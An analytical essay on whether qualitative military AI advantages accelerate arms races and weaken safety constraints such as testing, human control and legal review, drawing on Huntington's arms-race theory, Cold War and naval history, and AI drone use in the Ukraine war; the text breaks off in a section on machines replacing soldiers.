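# Do Qualitative Military AI Advantages Speed Up Arms Races and Weaken Safety Constraints?

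## Better weapons, more weapons, and the rules that restrain them

States build military strength by adding more of the weapons they already have or by replacing them with better ones. Artificial intelligence (AI) has become a main way to improve weapons. Both armies in the Ukraine war now fly drones that use it. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, has warned that AI may be taking the lead in combat decisions by 2027, as Kakissis reported in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026). In the United States, the head of the Pentagon, Pete Hegseth, announced plans in September 2026 for a twelfth combatant command, one of the military's top operational headquarters. It would be called the Autonomous Warfare Command, according to *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026).

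This shift raises two worries, which people often express as one. The first is that AI advantages speed up arms competition, because when one state gains an edge, its rivals hurry to match it. The second is that faster competition weakens safety constraints, meaning the rules and practices that limit how states field or use a weapon, to prevent accidents, unlawful harm or unintended escalation.

Military AI advantages could speed up an arms race without weakening safety constraints, or weaken the constraints without an arms race. Two rivals might spend heavily on AI weapons and still test them hard, since a weapon that fails in combat is of little use. Testing might also suffer without an arms race in any strict sense. The defense analyst Scharre (2021) takes roughly this position in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*. He denies that an AI arms race exists but warns that belief in one could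 lead militaries to cut corners. Budgets and force levels are evidence about an arms race, while test records and rules of use are evidence about safety constraints.

### What counts as an arms race

The political scientist Huntington (1958), in *Arms Races*, gave the classic definition of an arms race as a "progressive, competitive peacetime increase in armaments" by two states or coalitions, arising from conflicting purposes or mutual fears. The growth of the US Navy in the 1880s and 1890s doesn't qualify, because it was apparently not a response to any other power. Huntington also rejected the idea of a "general" arms race among many countries, which he thought was at most a number of two-sided rivalries added together. Because the definition covers only peacetime, it also excludes the drone competition between Russia and Ukraine, although that war supplies much of the evidence on how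 states field AI-enabled weapons.

In Huntington's account, each side must also set its armaments according to the other's, so it needs to know what the other has. Even information about troop numbers was poor in 1914, when the Germans believed that the French army had 121,000 more men than their own, while the French believed that the German army was larger by 134,000. Information about AI will hardly be better, because, as Scharre points out, nobody can count AI systems the way they count ships or missiles.

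In 1979, Michael Wallace set a stricter test for an arms race, which Scharre restates. Military spending in two or more countries must grow abnormally fast at the same time, and the rivalry itself must cause the growth, not domestic pressures. The countries must have roughly comparable capabilities, and their foreign and defense policies must depend heavily on one another. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation. In an arms race, it exceeds 10 percent and may reach 20 or 25. At 4.5 percent a year, a budget doubles in about sixteen years, at 10 percent in a little over seven, and at 25 percent in about three.

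Wallace used his measure to study whether arms races turn disputes into wars, and Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, notes that critics faulted both his index and his sample of disputes. A plainer problem with applying his measure to AI is that it tracks only money. A state that installs new guidance software in drones it already owns may gain a lot while spending very little. Two rivals could do this for years while their budgets grew at the ordinary rate. That would be an arms race under Huntington's definition, which allows for increases in quality, but not under Wallace's. Some of the disagreement over whether an AI arms race exists is about which definition to use.

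A state can end up in an arms race without wanting one. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) explains that this happens because many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make others less safe. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same ships could raid a foreign coast, cut off a rival's trade and isolate its colonies, so they threatened Germany whatever Britain intended. When Germany began to build a powerful fleet of its own, Britain objected that it could only be an offensive weapon.

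### The weapons now in use

An AI-enabled weapon is a weapon, or a system that helps choose targets, in which AI helps find or identify targets, make decisions, or guide the weapon. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, list 26 such systems from public records and mark 14 of them, from seven countries, as deployed by 2024. Several, including Turkey's Kargu and Russia's Lancet, are loitering munitions, drones that wait over an area and then crash into a target. The Lancet reportedly has AI-based targeting, and Russian forces have used it widely in Ukraine.

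Other AI-enabled systems, such as the American Project Maven and the Israeli Lavender, are software that sorts through data and proposes targets for commanders. People and other weapons carry out the attacks.

Drones that guide themselves to a target differ in how much of the targeting they do, and this small technical difference matters a great deal. With "last-mile" guidance, a human operator picks the target and the AI helps the drone home in on it. Russia went further with the Molniya drones it tested over Zaporizhzhia between May and July 2026, according to Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026). The operators designated an area or a target, and once the drone was close, its software selected the particular object to strike. On July 6 one of these drones flew toward a filling station and selected what were probably its propane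 tanks. Three people died. Ukrainian specialists who examined the guidance module found software trained to recognize such stations, running on an NVIDIA Jetson Orin, a small computer made for civilian use.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. The July Molniya comes at least very close to meeting this definition, while a drone with last-mile guidance does not. More such weapons are appearing. On December 2, 2026, Russia struck Kyiv with drones that use an autonomous guidance system, and Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, adds that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets with no operator. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, writes that the Pentagon is pushing AI into its weapons while no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The United States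 has offered the United Nations a definition much like the one above, but Simmons-Edler and colleagues note critics' objection that it could cover naval mines and heat-seeking missiles.

### Where quality turns into quantity

A qualitative advantage is superiority from better weapons, sensors, software or methods, not from larger numbers. Huntington distinguished quantitative arms races, in which rivals add more of the weapons or troops they already have, from qualitative ones, in which they replace existing weapons with new, more effective ones. A quantitative race takes money, people and factories, while a qualitative race takes invention. France and Germany ran a mostly quantitative race between 1871 and 1914. Germany, for instance, added 25,000 men through its army bill of 1880 and gave military reforms abroad as the reason.

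Huntington thought most arms races contain both qualitative and quantitative elements. One example is the race to build dreadnoughts, battleships that outclassed every other ship when they appeared in the early twentieth century. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, treat the dreadnought's introduction as a qualitative change and the contest between Britain and Germany to build more dreadnoughts as a quantitative one.

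The line between better weapons and more weapons is fairly clear for battleships, but not for AI. Software that improves a drone's aim is an advance in quality. But software that can also finish the flight or choose the target needs less of a human operator's time, and the supply of trained operators is one of the limits on how many drones an army can fly. Copying a working program costs almost nothing, so an army may use its advance in quality to field thousands of cheap, individually unremarkable autonomous drones.

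Garfinkel and Dafoe expect AI to bring an enormous range of qualitative changes to war, but they argue that some applications will mostly supply more of an existing force. They think the effects of these applications are easier to foresee because nobody has to guess at tactics that do not exist yet. Their two examples are drone swarms, in which the number of drones may matter more than how good each one is, and software that searches for security flaws in other software.

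It is tempting to think that if both sides get more of the same thing, the increases cancel out. They may not. In a longer paper, Garfinkel and Dafoe's *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), a simple model of cyberattack shows why. Suppose that a defender's systems contain N flaws. The attacker puts in enough effort to find A of them and the defender enough to find D, and the two search independently. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender has missed it, so the attacker can expect to end up with

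min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

usable flaws. Take ten flaws and equal effort on both sides. If each side finds two, the attacker has 1.6 usable flaws on average. If each finds five, the attacker has 2.5. If each finds all ten, the attacker has none. Growth helps the attacker at first and the defender later, though the two sides stay level throughout.

The model is an idealization, and the pattern does not hold for every weapon. With missiles fired at a ship, Garfinkel and Dafoe expect growth to keep favoring the attacker, because a defender's missiles would get in each other's way if there were enough to fill the sky. Doubling the missiles on both sides doubles the expected hits in their formula for that case. Drones can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn, so a defender might eventually saturate the air around a target with them. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this plausible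 but far from certain.

A state can therefore match its rival copy for copy, at equal quality, and still become easier to attack. It is also not obvious whether an AI race would be qualitative or quantitative, which must be decided before applying Huntington's theory that qualitative races are less likely to end in war.

### Five kinds of safety constraint

The relevant constraints are testing, human control over attacks, legal review and civilian protection, supplier limits, and international commitments. They apply at different points in a weapon's life, and a state may loosen one while keeping the others.

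Testing and evaluation checks whether a system works reliably and safely, before and after a military fields it. Scharre recounts how the program for the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft with tilting rotors, cut its testing short. Under schedule pressure, its managers carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic condition called a vortex ring state. In April 2000 the condition caused a crash that killed 19 service members. Scharre quotes the program manager admitting that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than finishing the tests. That pressure came from a budget, not a rival, so safety can erode without an arms race. AI makes testing harder, because a model trained on many landscapes may pass its trials in temperate Europe and then do badly in the tropics, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that such failures are hard to detect.

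Human control can mean that an operator confirms each target, which is the step missing from the Molniya strike in July. It can also mean a design requirement. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, 3000.09, requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate" levels of human judgment over the use of force, which leaves a lot of room for interpretation.

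Article 36 of the first 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined it to determine, when they develop or acquire a new weapon, whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The protocol also requires attackers to distinguish civilian objects from military ones. This is harder for software than recognizing objects, because correctly identifying a filling station does not establish whether it is a lawful target at a given time.

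Suppliers can also set limits through contracts, terms of use or published policy. Google's AI principles ruled out work on weapons from 2018 until the company dropped that pledge in February 2025. Such limits last only as long as the supplier wants them to, and they work only where the supplier can see who is using the product. The civilian NVIDIA computers in Russian drones suggest that products can reach users the supplier cannot monitor.

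International commitments bind several states at once, which should ease the fear that restraint will give others an advantage. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 restricted the naval race that was starting among the United States, Britain and Japan. According to Huntington, the balance it set lasted until 1934, when the groups then controlling Japan would no longer accept a smaller fleet. AI weapons have no such treaty. Simmons-Edler and colleagues found in 2025 that no binding standards governed how states design, validate or deploy military AI, and that policymakers may resist regulating alone for fear of falling behind.

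## The view that competing on quality keeps the peace

Huntington thought that a race for better weapons was less likely to end in war than a race for more of them. In 1958, when the United States and the Soviet Union had hydrogen bombs and were competing to build long-range missiles, he suggested that a qualitative arms race between them might be "a most desirable form of competition". If he was right, a shift toward AI could speed up military competition and still make war less likely. He gave two reasons for his view, one about the balance of power and one about money and public feeling.

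### Every new weapon restarts the race

In a quantitative race, the state with more resources and determination usually pulls ahead, and a rival that falls well behind seldom catches up. Huntington compares this to a marathon of unknown length, which ends when one runner drops from exhaustion or the one about to lose pulls out a gun. He compares a qualitative race to a series of hundred-yard dashes. Each new weapon makes the old ones less useful, so a state that was hopelessly behind in the old weapon starts almost level in the new one. The faster the innovation, the less time either side has to build up a lead, and Huntington wrote that qualitative superiority, once achieved, "is always lost."

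Competing on quality can keep the peace only if rivals get new weapons at about the same time. Before the First World War they did, because private arms firms sold to any government that would pay. Governments later moved much of the research into secret laboratories, but Huntington thought this made little difference, since separate teams working on the same problem tend to reach the same answer at about the same time. The Soviet Union had an atomic bomb four years after the United States and a hydrogen weapon ten months after. Slow production also helped, because a weapon took several years to go from design to large-scale production, and by then the rival had heard of it and started its own program.

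Slow production is a weaker safeguard when the advance is software for drones an army already owns. A lead might then matter in battle before the rival could counter it.

Huntington argues that parity keeps the peace because war is less likely between equals whose grievances are also about equal. He thinks war is most likely just before superiority passes from one side to the other. He also holds that the danger of war is highest at the start of an arms race, when the challenged state must decide how to react, and that it falls as the race goes on. Yet he says that when innovation is rapid, arms races are "always beginning, never ending." This is awkward for his argument, because if each new weapon starts a new race, each should also bring back the high danger of war found at the start.

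He would presumably answer that a new weapon does not reopen the political quarrel. Each side still wants the same ratio of strength as before, but in ironclads instead of wooden ships. This argument is reassuring as long as both sides expect to catch up. A state that doubts it can catch up has a reason to attack while it is still strong.

Intriligator and Brito (1984), in *Can Arms Races Lead to the Outbreak of War?*, raised a similar worry using a mathematical model of a missile war between two nuclear states. They showed that a qualitative race can promote crisis instability, a condition in which each side has more reason to strike first once a crisis begins. Mayer (1986), in *Arms Races and War Initiation*, objected that their results depend on questionable assumptions about when a state would launch a nuclear attack and what nuclear war would be like.

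### Ironclads and dreadnoughts

The best example supporting the theory is the mid-nineteenth-century naval race between France and Britain. For nearly a hundred years, the French navy had been about two-thirds as strong as the British. In 1841 France tried to close the gap with numbers, raising its number of seamen almost to Britain's. Under Napoleon III, France turned to new kinds of ship. By 1858 each navy had 29 steam-powered ships of the line, the largest warships of the time, though Britain still had far more sailing ships.

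France then began building ironclads, warships protected by iron armor, starting four in 1858 and two more in 1859. The British Admiralty kept building wooden ships through 1860, and in 1861 it made its largest request ever for timber. In May 1861 France had 15 ironclads built or under construction, and Britain had 7. By 1866 Britain had 19 and France 13, and the British ships carried heavier guns. The two navies had returned to roughly their original ratio.

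So a new weapon did make the two countries equal for about five years, until the richer one outbuilt the poorer one. Huntington grants that innovation favors the weaker side "at least temporarily," but the theory requires lasting parity. That is possible only if the next invention arrives before the richer state finishes building up its stock of the current weapon.

The dreadnought is a harder case for him. The British navy's old policy was never to introduce a ship that made its own fleet obsolete, and to build furiously if someone else did. In 1904 Admiral John Fisher reversed this policy by proposing a battleship armed entirely with big guns. Other navies were moving toward the same design, and he wanted Britain to get there first. As a result, by one naval expert's reckoning, Britain had to write off 75 warships and Germany only 28.

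Many Germans welcomed the dreadnought because it gave them another chance to catch up with Britain. Germany had 26 older battleships to Britain's 63, or about 41 percent. It did better in dreadnought battleships and battle cruisers, but its strength peaked at 64 percent of Britain's in 1911. Huntington argues that if Germany had produced a still better ship in 1909, Britain would have had to start again and could never have secured its lead. He may be right, but Germany produced no such ship, and Britain kept a wide lead, though a narrower one than it had in older battleships.

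### From "How much?" to "How soon?"

Huntington's other reason is that a quantitative race requires a government to take more and more money and men from civilian life. To make people accept this, the government stirs up hostility toward the enemy, which is hard to calm afterward. Eventually the burden and tension of continuing the race may seem worse than war.

In a qualitative race the main choice is between old weapons and new ones, so states decide how soon to adopt new weapons rather than how much to arm. Scientists become almost as important as generals, and small specialist firms matter more than mass producers. Most of the public need not take part. Spending need not rise, even when the new weapons cost more, as long as the military retires the old ones.

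Huntington supports this with British naval budgets. Spending fell from £12.8 million in 1859 to under £11 million in 1867, while ironclads were replacing wooden ships. It fell again from £35.5 million in 1903-04 to £32.2 million in 1908-09, around the time the dreadnought was introduced, and the estimates for building and repairing ships fell more sharply, by about 17 percent.

These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because all three comparisons start when spending was unusually high and would probably have fallen regardless of technology. In 1859 Britain was in one of its panics about a French invasion, and by 1867 France had given up the challenge. In 1903-04 Britain was still racing against France and Russia, but that competition ended soon afterward. His American example, the fall in military budgets while the armed forces adopted nuclear weapons between 1953 and 1956, begins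 in the last year of the Korean War.

The second British comparison also ends too early. In 1909 the government wrongly suspected that Germany was secretly building faster than it had announced, so it ordered four extra dreadnoughts. Britain's naval estimates then passed £40 million in 1910-11 and £50 million in 1914-15. Building dreadnoughts in large numbers strained the budget, though inventing them had not. This is consistent with Huntington's description of a qualitative race as a series of separate races, each to accumulate the latest weapon, but not with his claim that such races put little strain on taxpayers.

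### The record of thirteen races

Huntington listed thirteen arms races, from the Anglo-French naval race to the nuclear race between the United States and the Soviet Union. The Federation of American Scientists, an arms control group founded by atomic scientists, added labels classifying each race as quantitative or qualitative when it reprinted his essay in 1987. Twelve of the races had ended by then. The editor credited the labels to Charles Fairbanks of Johns Hopkins University "and others."

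| Kind of race | Ended in war | Ended by arms control | Petered out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Mixed | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The pattern fits Huntington's prediction, but it rests on very few cases. If the kind of race made no difference, a split at least this favorable to his prediction would still occur by chance about one time in eight. Four of the five races that ended in war ended in the Second World War, so the table covers only two wars. It includes no finished race that was mainly qualitative. The people who labeled the races also knew how each one had ended.

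The labels are also open to dispute. *The arms race* (2012), a chapter in *The Cambridge History of War*, describes the quarter century before 1914 as richer in technological advances than any earlier era and treats those advances as just as important as the numbers. It also concludes that the competition did not lead directly to war. If the French-German land race of 1911 to 1914 counted as mixed on these grounds, there would be three wars in five quantitative races and two in seven mixed ones, which is hardly a pattern.

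Even if the pattern is strong, the prospect of war could be causing quantitative races, rather than the reverse. An editorial note in the reprint points out that a state expecting war soon needs more of the weapons it has now, while a state expecting years of peace can wait for better ones. Quantitative races would then end in war because war was already coming, and switching to quality would not make anyone safer.

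### Do arms races lead to war at all?

Political scientists later tried to settle the broader question with larger samples. Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, examined 99 serious disputes between major powers. He estimated how fast each country's military spending was growing and multiplied the two rates, so the result was high only if both sides were arming quickly. War followed 23 of the 28 disputes that came after an arms race (82 percent) and 3 of the other 71 (4 percent).

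Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, tried to reproduce the earlier finding that arms races make disputes more likely to become wars. He used major-power disputes from 1816 to 1970 and corrected what he saw as faults in the original coding and index. He found no apparent relationship between arms races and escalation. Only 25 percent of the disputes that followed a mutual buildup became wars, and almost 77 percent of the wars had no arms race before them.

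Sample reexamined the debate in 1997 using the measures of Wallace's critics. She found a link between arms races and war whichever measure or set of disputes she used, though it was much weaker than the one Wallace had reported. In one test with 257 disputes, 14 of the 53 that followed an arms race became wars (26 percent), compared with 17 of the other 204 (8 percent). The result changed little when she left out the most contested country pairs in the world wars. She also found that many of the arms races earlier studies had counted as peaceful were between countries that went to war within the next five years.

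Arms races are therefore a bad sign, but most disputes that follow one end without war. The link between arms races and war also does not prove that the weapons cause the wars, because enemies who expect to fight tend to arm. Glaser argues in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?* that a buildup can be a state's best choice in a threatening situation, even if it provokes a war. He calls a buildup dangerous when it does not suit the state's situation.

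In 2011, Toby Rider, Michael Findley and Paul Diehl examined the role of long-standing rivalry. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, summarize the evidence as showing that arms races are most dangerous within an existing rivalry, where they are associated with a markedly higher probability of war. They apply this to AI because the United States and China are already rivals, but they acknowledge that the two countries may be modernizing in parallel more than responding to each other, which would weaken the comparison.

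None of this work tests Huntington's main claim. The researchers did not separate qualitative arms races from quantitative ones, and measures based on spending miss a qualitative race that leaves budgets flat. Wallace would have counted any dispute during such a race among his 71 disputes without an arms race, only three of which led to war. That would fit Huntington's claim, but the figures don't show how many of the 71 involved a qualitative race.

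### The Cold War as a test

In *The US/Soviet Arms Competition* (1974), Jennings, an American army colonel at the National War College, tried to separate quantitative from qualitative arms races by setting thresholds for each. A quantitative race required increases averaging at least 5 percent a year for three years, with a matching increase by the other side soon afterward. A qualitative race required a new kind of weapon to make the old kind obsolete about every five years.

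By these tests, the United States and the Soviet Union ran a quantitative race from 1949 to 1953 and possibly another from 1961 to 1968. They ran a qualitative race in long-range nuclear weapons throughout. Jennings counted six revolutionary changes in 28 years, from the first atomic bombers to missiles that carried several separately aimed warheads.

Fear declined as the race became more qualitative, much as Huntington had expected. In American polls, the share of people with a favorable opinion of the Soviet Union rose from 5 percent in 1954 to 34 percent in 1973. Adjusted for inflation, both countries' military spending roughly tripled in the 25 years after 1947, but from the mid-1950s the burden on their populations shrank because their economies were growing.

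Jennings was right to give the theory only qualified support. The Soviet Union had to keep forces on its border with China, which gave it less freedom to threaten the West. Each superpower could also destroy the other with nuclear weapons, which would make any government cautious. With only one rivalry to study, nobody can separate the effects of these conditions from the effect of competing on quality.

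He also found that competition in quality kept leading to competition in quantity, and vice versa. The Soviet Union seemed to make up for worse weapons by building more of them. Missiles with several warheads were a qualitative change that made single-warhead missiles obsolescent, but they also multiplied the number of targets each side could hit. American scientists estimated that the United States would have more than 10,000 separately targetable nuclear weapons when its programs were complete.

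By 1987 the arms race had gone on for forty years without a war between the superpowers. This did not reassure Jeremy Stone, the director of the Federation of American Scientists, who published a reply alongside Huntington's essay. He thought the real danger was a small clash growing into a war nobody wanted, which a technical lead would not help prevent. Stone accepted that the risk in any one year might be low, but he objected to running it for decades longer than necessary. Small annual risks do add up, since a 1 percent chance of war each year means about a 26 percent chance over thirty years.

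Stone also doubted that the leading side could count on parity to keep things calm. The Soviet Union might take the lead at some point. The West could safely let its rival catch up, but a determined Soviet leadership might use its advantage before the West recovered.

### Why numbers are easier to limit

Huntington thought quality was the safer thing to compete on, so he concluded that arms control should not restrict it. Successful agreements, which he defined as those lasting five years or more, had generally limited numbers. A government can decide how many ships to build, but it has much less control over what scientists discover. Limits on numbers also push states to compete on quality. Limiting new weapons has the opposite effect, and he warned that a ban on building and testing long-range missiles "might well be disastrous" if both sides responded by building more bombers and bases.

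He thought narrow agreements worked best, especially when they covered weapons that were losing importance. The Washington treaty of 1922 limited battleships at a time when many Americans thought the battleship was past its peak. Britain and Germany failed to agree on the size of their navies before 1914 but did so in 1935, when both cared more about aircraft. Jennings adds that limits on quality are hard to verify and cannot cover weapons nobody has thought of yet.

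This is discouraging for anyone who wants to restrain AI weapons. Current talks on autonomous weapons are mostly about what they may do, which is a limit on quality, and a cap on numbers makes little sense for software that anyone can copy. Huntington's reasoning also suggests that rivals will feel little pressure to agree, unlike Argentina and Chile, which ended their naval race in 1902 because both were running out of money. He concluded that a qualitative race is less likely than a quantitative one to end in war, but also less likely to end in an agreement or in victory for either side, so it may simply continue.

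### What the theory leaves out

Huntington was asking when arms races lead governments to war, not how often new weapons fail, how well they are tested, or whom they kill by mistake. A qualitative race could keep the peace between two great powers for decades while both fielded unreliable weapons and used them in smaller wars.

People who care about safety also worry about the question "How soon?" In the debates over the dreadnought and the hydrogen bomb, some statesmen and experts wanted to go slowly. Huntington thought events had proved them wrong, because the rival soon built the same weapon. But he judged the decision by whether the rival would build the weapon too, and by that standard, waiting is almost never justified.

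Jennings allowed for more caution. He advised the United States to introduce new weapons more deliberately where its existing ones were superior, and to save the "all-out" effort for cases where the adversary had jumped ahead in something critical. Under this advice, how much time a government has for testing depends on whether it thinks it is ahead. But under the parity that Huntington hoped for, neither government would be sure it was ahead, and each could easily conclude that it had no time to spare.

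## The view that AI advantages speed up the race and erode safety

Many critics of military AI worry mainly about testing, which Huntington's theory leaves out. In a 2015 open letter, AI and robotics researchers warned that if any major military power pushed ahead with AI weapons, a global arms race was "virtually inevitable." *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that such competition creates pressure to cut corners on testing and oversight.

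AI advantages could speed up the race and erode safety in several ways. A state might automate to keep up with a faster rival, prepare for the worst because it cannot measure the rival's capabilities, or hurry to use a lead before it fades. It might go to war more readily because fewer of its own soldiers would die. Its leaders might also cite the rivalry as a reason to lower safety standards. The evidence is stronger for some of these mechanisms than for others, and each could operate without the rest.

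### Fast decisions and bad ones

In May 2016, Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, asked what the United States should do if its competitors "go to Terminators" and these turned out to decide faster, "even if they're bad," while American machines were still only helping humans. Two months earlier, he had said that the United States would let machines make lethal decisions only in areas that move faster than human reactions, such as cyber and electronic warfare. He added that a competitor might be more willing to delegate to machines, and that the Pentagon had not fully worked out how it would compete. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, take this as an admission that American restraint might not last.

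A weapon that often picks the wrong target can still win if it is fast. Suppose a fight ends when one side hits the other. A human-controlled weapon always picks the right target but needs five seconds to fire. An autonomous weapon fires every second and picks the right target half the time. It gets four shots before the human fires, so it wins fifteen fights out of sixteen. It also hits the wrong thing about once per fight, which could be a rock or an ambulance. Much of the harm from bad decisions can fall on people outside the fight, so an army may accept those decisions for the sake of speed.

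In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre describes Work's problem as a classic security dilemma. Each side automates to keep up with the other, and both end up with less control and no lead. He calls this an "arms race in speed," borrowing the phrase from biologists, who use it for predators and prey that evolve in response to each other. If combat moved faster than political leaders could make decisions, they might struggle to limit or end a war.

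Scharre's example from outside war is high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell within milliseconds. It has contributed to "flash crashes," sudden price swings such as the one on the New York Stock Exchange on May 6, 2010. Altmann and Sauer give an example from 2011, when two booksellers' pricing programs reacted to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook cost $23.7 million on Amazon. They fear that two drone swarms facing each other in a crisis could escalate in a similar way. One swarm might mistake a glint of sunlight for a rocket and fire, and the other would fire back. Neither army could test beforehand how the swarms would interact, because neither would have the other's software.

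Stock exchanges handle flash crashes with circuit breakers, which automatically halt trading when prices move too fast. A regulator can impose these on every trader, but no authority can impose similar rules on states. During the Cold War, slow weapons gave people time to catch mistakes. Both superpowers received false warnings of nuclear attack, from causes such as sunlight on clouds, and had ten minutes or more to check them.

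The comparison with finance shows that automated systems can interact badly, but not that armies will hand control to them. High-frequency traders compete largely on speed, while armies must also move troops and supplies. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre said that logistics slow physical warfare, while cyberwarfare already moves at machine speed. Work's question is therefore more pressing for cyberattacks, missile defense and fights between swarms than for a campaign that lasts months.

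Armies also have reasons to keep control. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that militaries want their systems to work and that leaders want to decide for themselves whether a conflict escalates. Software that spots a missile launch sooner could give leaders more time to think. Breaking Defense (2017) reported that Work himself defended the Pentagon's slow testing procedures, which many people saw as obstacles to innovation. Two years later he told Breaking Defense that the US military would have no interest in an unsupervised killing machine. But those remarks about US preferences don't answer his 2016 question of what the United States would do if a rival had different ones.

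The desire for working weapons also has limits. Scharre notes that accidents unrelated to war killed more than 5,000 American service members between 2006 and 2020, and that militaries accept such losses as part of the job. Horowitz thinks the danger is greatest when people are more enthusiastic about a technology than its reliability justifies, because they then trust the machine over their own judgment. In 2003, misplaced confidence in the Patriot missile system's ability to tell friend from foe led to deadly friendly fire despite human oversight.

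Horowitz expects states to take bigger risks with AI in their nuclear forces if they doubt those forces would survive an attack. He names North Korea and possibly Pakistan as states that might be tempted to automate. This fits Work's fear that a less cautious rival would determine how fast others move. But Horowitz also says the evidence is too thin to support even a weak empirical claim about how AI will affect nuclear stability.

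### Weapons nobody can count

A state that cannot tell how strong its rival is may prepare for the worst. Meserole (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma*, argues that AI makes this problem worse because nobody knows how armies will use it or how powerful it will become. In the 1930s the major powers knew roughly what aircraft and mechanized artillery could do, but they didn't learn how those weapons would work together in battle until Germany overran Poland and France.

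AI is also easy to hide. Altmann and Sauer note that an autonomous drone may look identical to a remotely controlled one, and that the difference could be a single checkbox in its software. Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, adds that civilians and militaries increasingly use the same AI models, so states may misread how a rival is using them. A planner who sees a thousand remotely controlled drones across the border cannot rule out that they will be autonomous tomorrow. The cautious assumption is that they will be, and a state that assumes this is less willing to wait for a two-year test program.

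This is plausible, but states also assumed the worst about weapons they could count, as Britain did about German battleships in 1909. AI is less secret than Cold War nuclear programs were. Private companies develop most of it and sell it openly, and Meserole notes that markets therefore reveal a lot about what it can do. Militaries can also choose to show what they have, as the Chinese navy did when it tested a fleet of more than 50 drones.

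Uncertainty may not make states assume the worst. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, worry about the opposite mistake, in which two states go to war because each thinks it has a good chance of winning. A state that overestimates its rival will tend to build more weapons but hesitate to attack, while one that underestimates its rival will be readier to fight. *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* argues that cooperation looks more attractive when nobody can be confident of coming out ahead, because trying to dominate is risky. The same uncertainty can therefore lead states to arm, fight or cooperate, so it cannot by itself show that an arms race will speed up.

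### Using a lead before it fades

Altmann and Sauer think a lead in autonomous weapons would probably be short, since autonomy is mostly software, which rivals can copy or steal. They find this alarming because a state that expects to lose its advantage in two years has a reason to field the weapon now, and perhaps to use it. Huntington, by contrast, found it reassuring that technical leads do not last.

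American defense writers already apply this reasoning to fielding AI. An article in War on the Rocks warns that the American models the US military relies on are losing their lead because of distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another. It recommends that the Pentagon place liaisons inside AI companies, arrange early access to breakthrough models, and adapt them faster. The article calls for this adaptation to be both safe and fast, but a short-lived advantage leaves less time to achieve both.

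Altmann and Sauer think that autonomous swarms spare the attacker's soldiers, are cheap, and are hard to stop because they can come from many directions at once. None of these features is decisive alone, but Altmann and Sauer believe that together they give a state a strong incentive to be "first on the offensive." In 2016 the Pentagon demonstrated a swarm of 103 Perdix drones, small aircraft that fighter jets can release in flight.

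Research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed humans at most cognitive tasks, complicates this view. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether states might go to war to secure the advantages of AGI or deny them to rivals. According to the newsletter Import AI, a related paper from RAND, an American research organization, concludes that such attacks are most likely when leaders expect the advantage to be decisive and durable. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also argue that the expectation of a lasting advantage drives an all-out race.

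The danger therefore depends on how long a lead lasts. When it is short, the leader is tempted to act before it ends, but the laggard can wait. The laggard may want to attack before it is too late if the lead is long, while the leader can relax. Someone who argues that AI leads are both fleeting and permanently decisive is combining two mostly incompatible fears.

Attacking first also makes sense only if the attack is likely to work. Some analysts fear that AI could find and destroy a country's nuclear missiles before the country could launch them. According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligent attacker. Horowitz explains that missiles on trucks are hard to destroy because an attacker would have to track all of them across a large country at once, send their locations to its forces, and hit them all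 before they moved. Rendall and colleagues answer that unfounded fears of a first strike could still make states quick to attack in a crisis.

Cheap drones may favor the defender in conventional war, because a defender can use them to constantly watch the open ground an attacker has to cross and to attack from the air. Altmann and Sauer expected swarms to overwhelm defenses, but they admitted it was unclear how well countermeasures such as jammers, lasers and nets would work. Kempkey and colleagues think smaller wars are likely to speed up military AI competition by showing which weapons work. In their view, whether this makes a great-power war more likely depends partly on whether the new weapons favor attack or defense.

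If AI weapons favor defense, countries have much less reason to attack early. But a country that fears invasion still has reason to field its defensive drones before the invasion comes, so it could end up using poorly tested weapons even if no one has planned a surprise attack.

### When machines replace soldiers

In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) argue that autonomous weapons would make it easier for leaders to start wars, even if every weapon worked as intended. They observe that militaries want to take their soldiers out of direct combat. Soldiers' deaths are a large part of what makes an offensive war politically difficult for leaders, and fewer soldiers would die if machines did the fighting.

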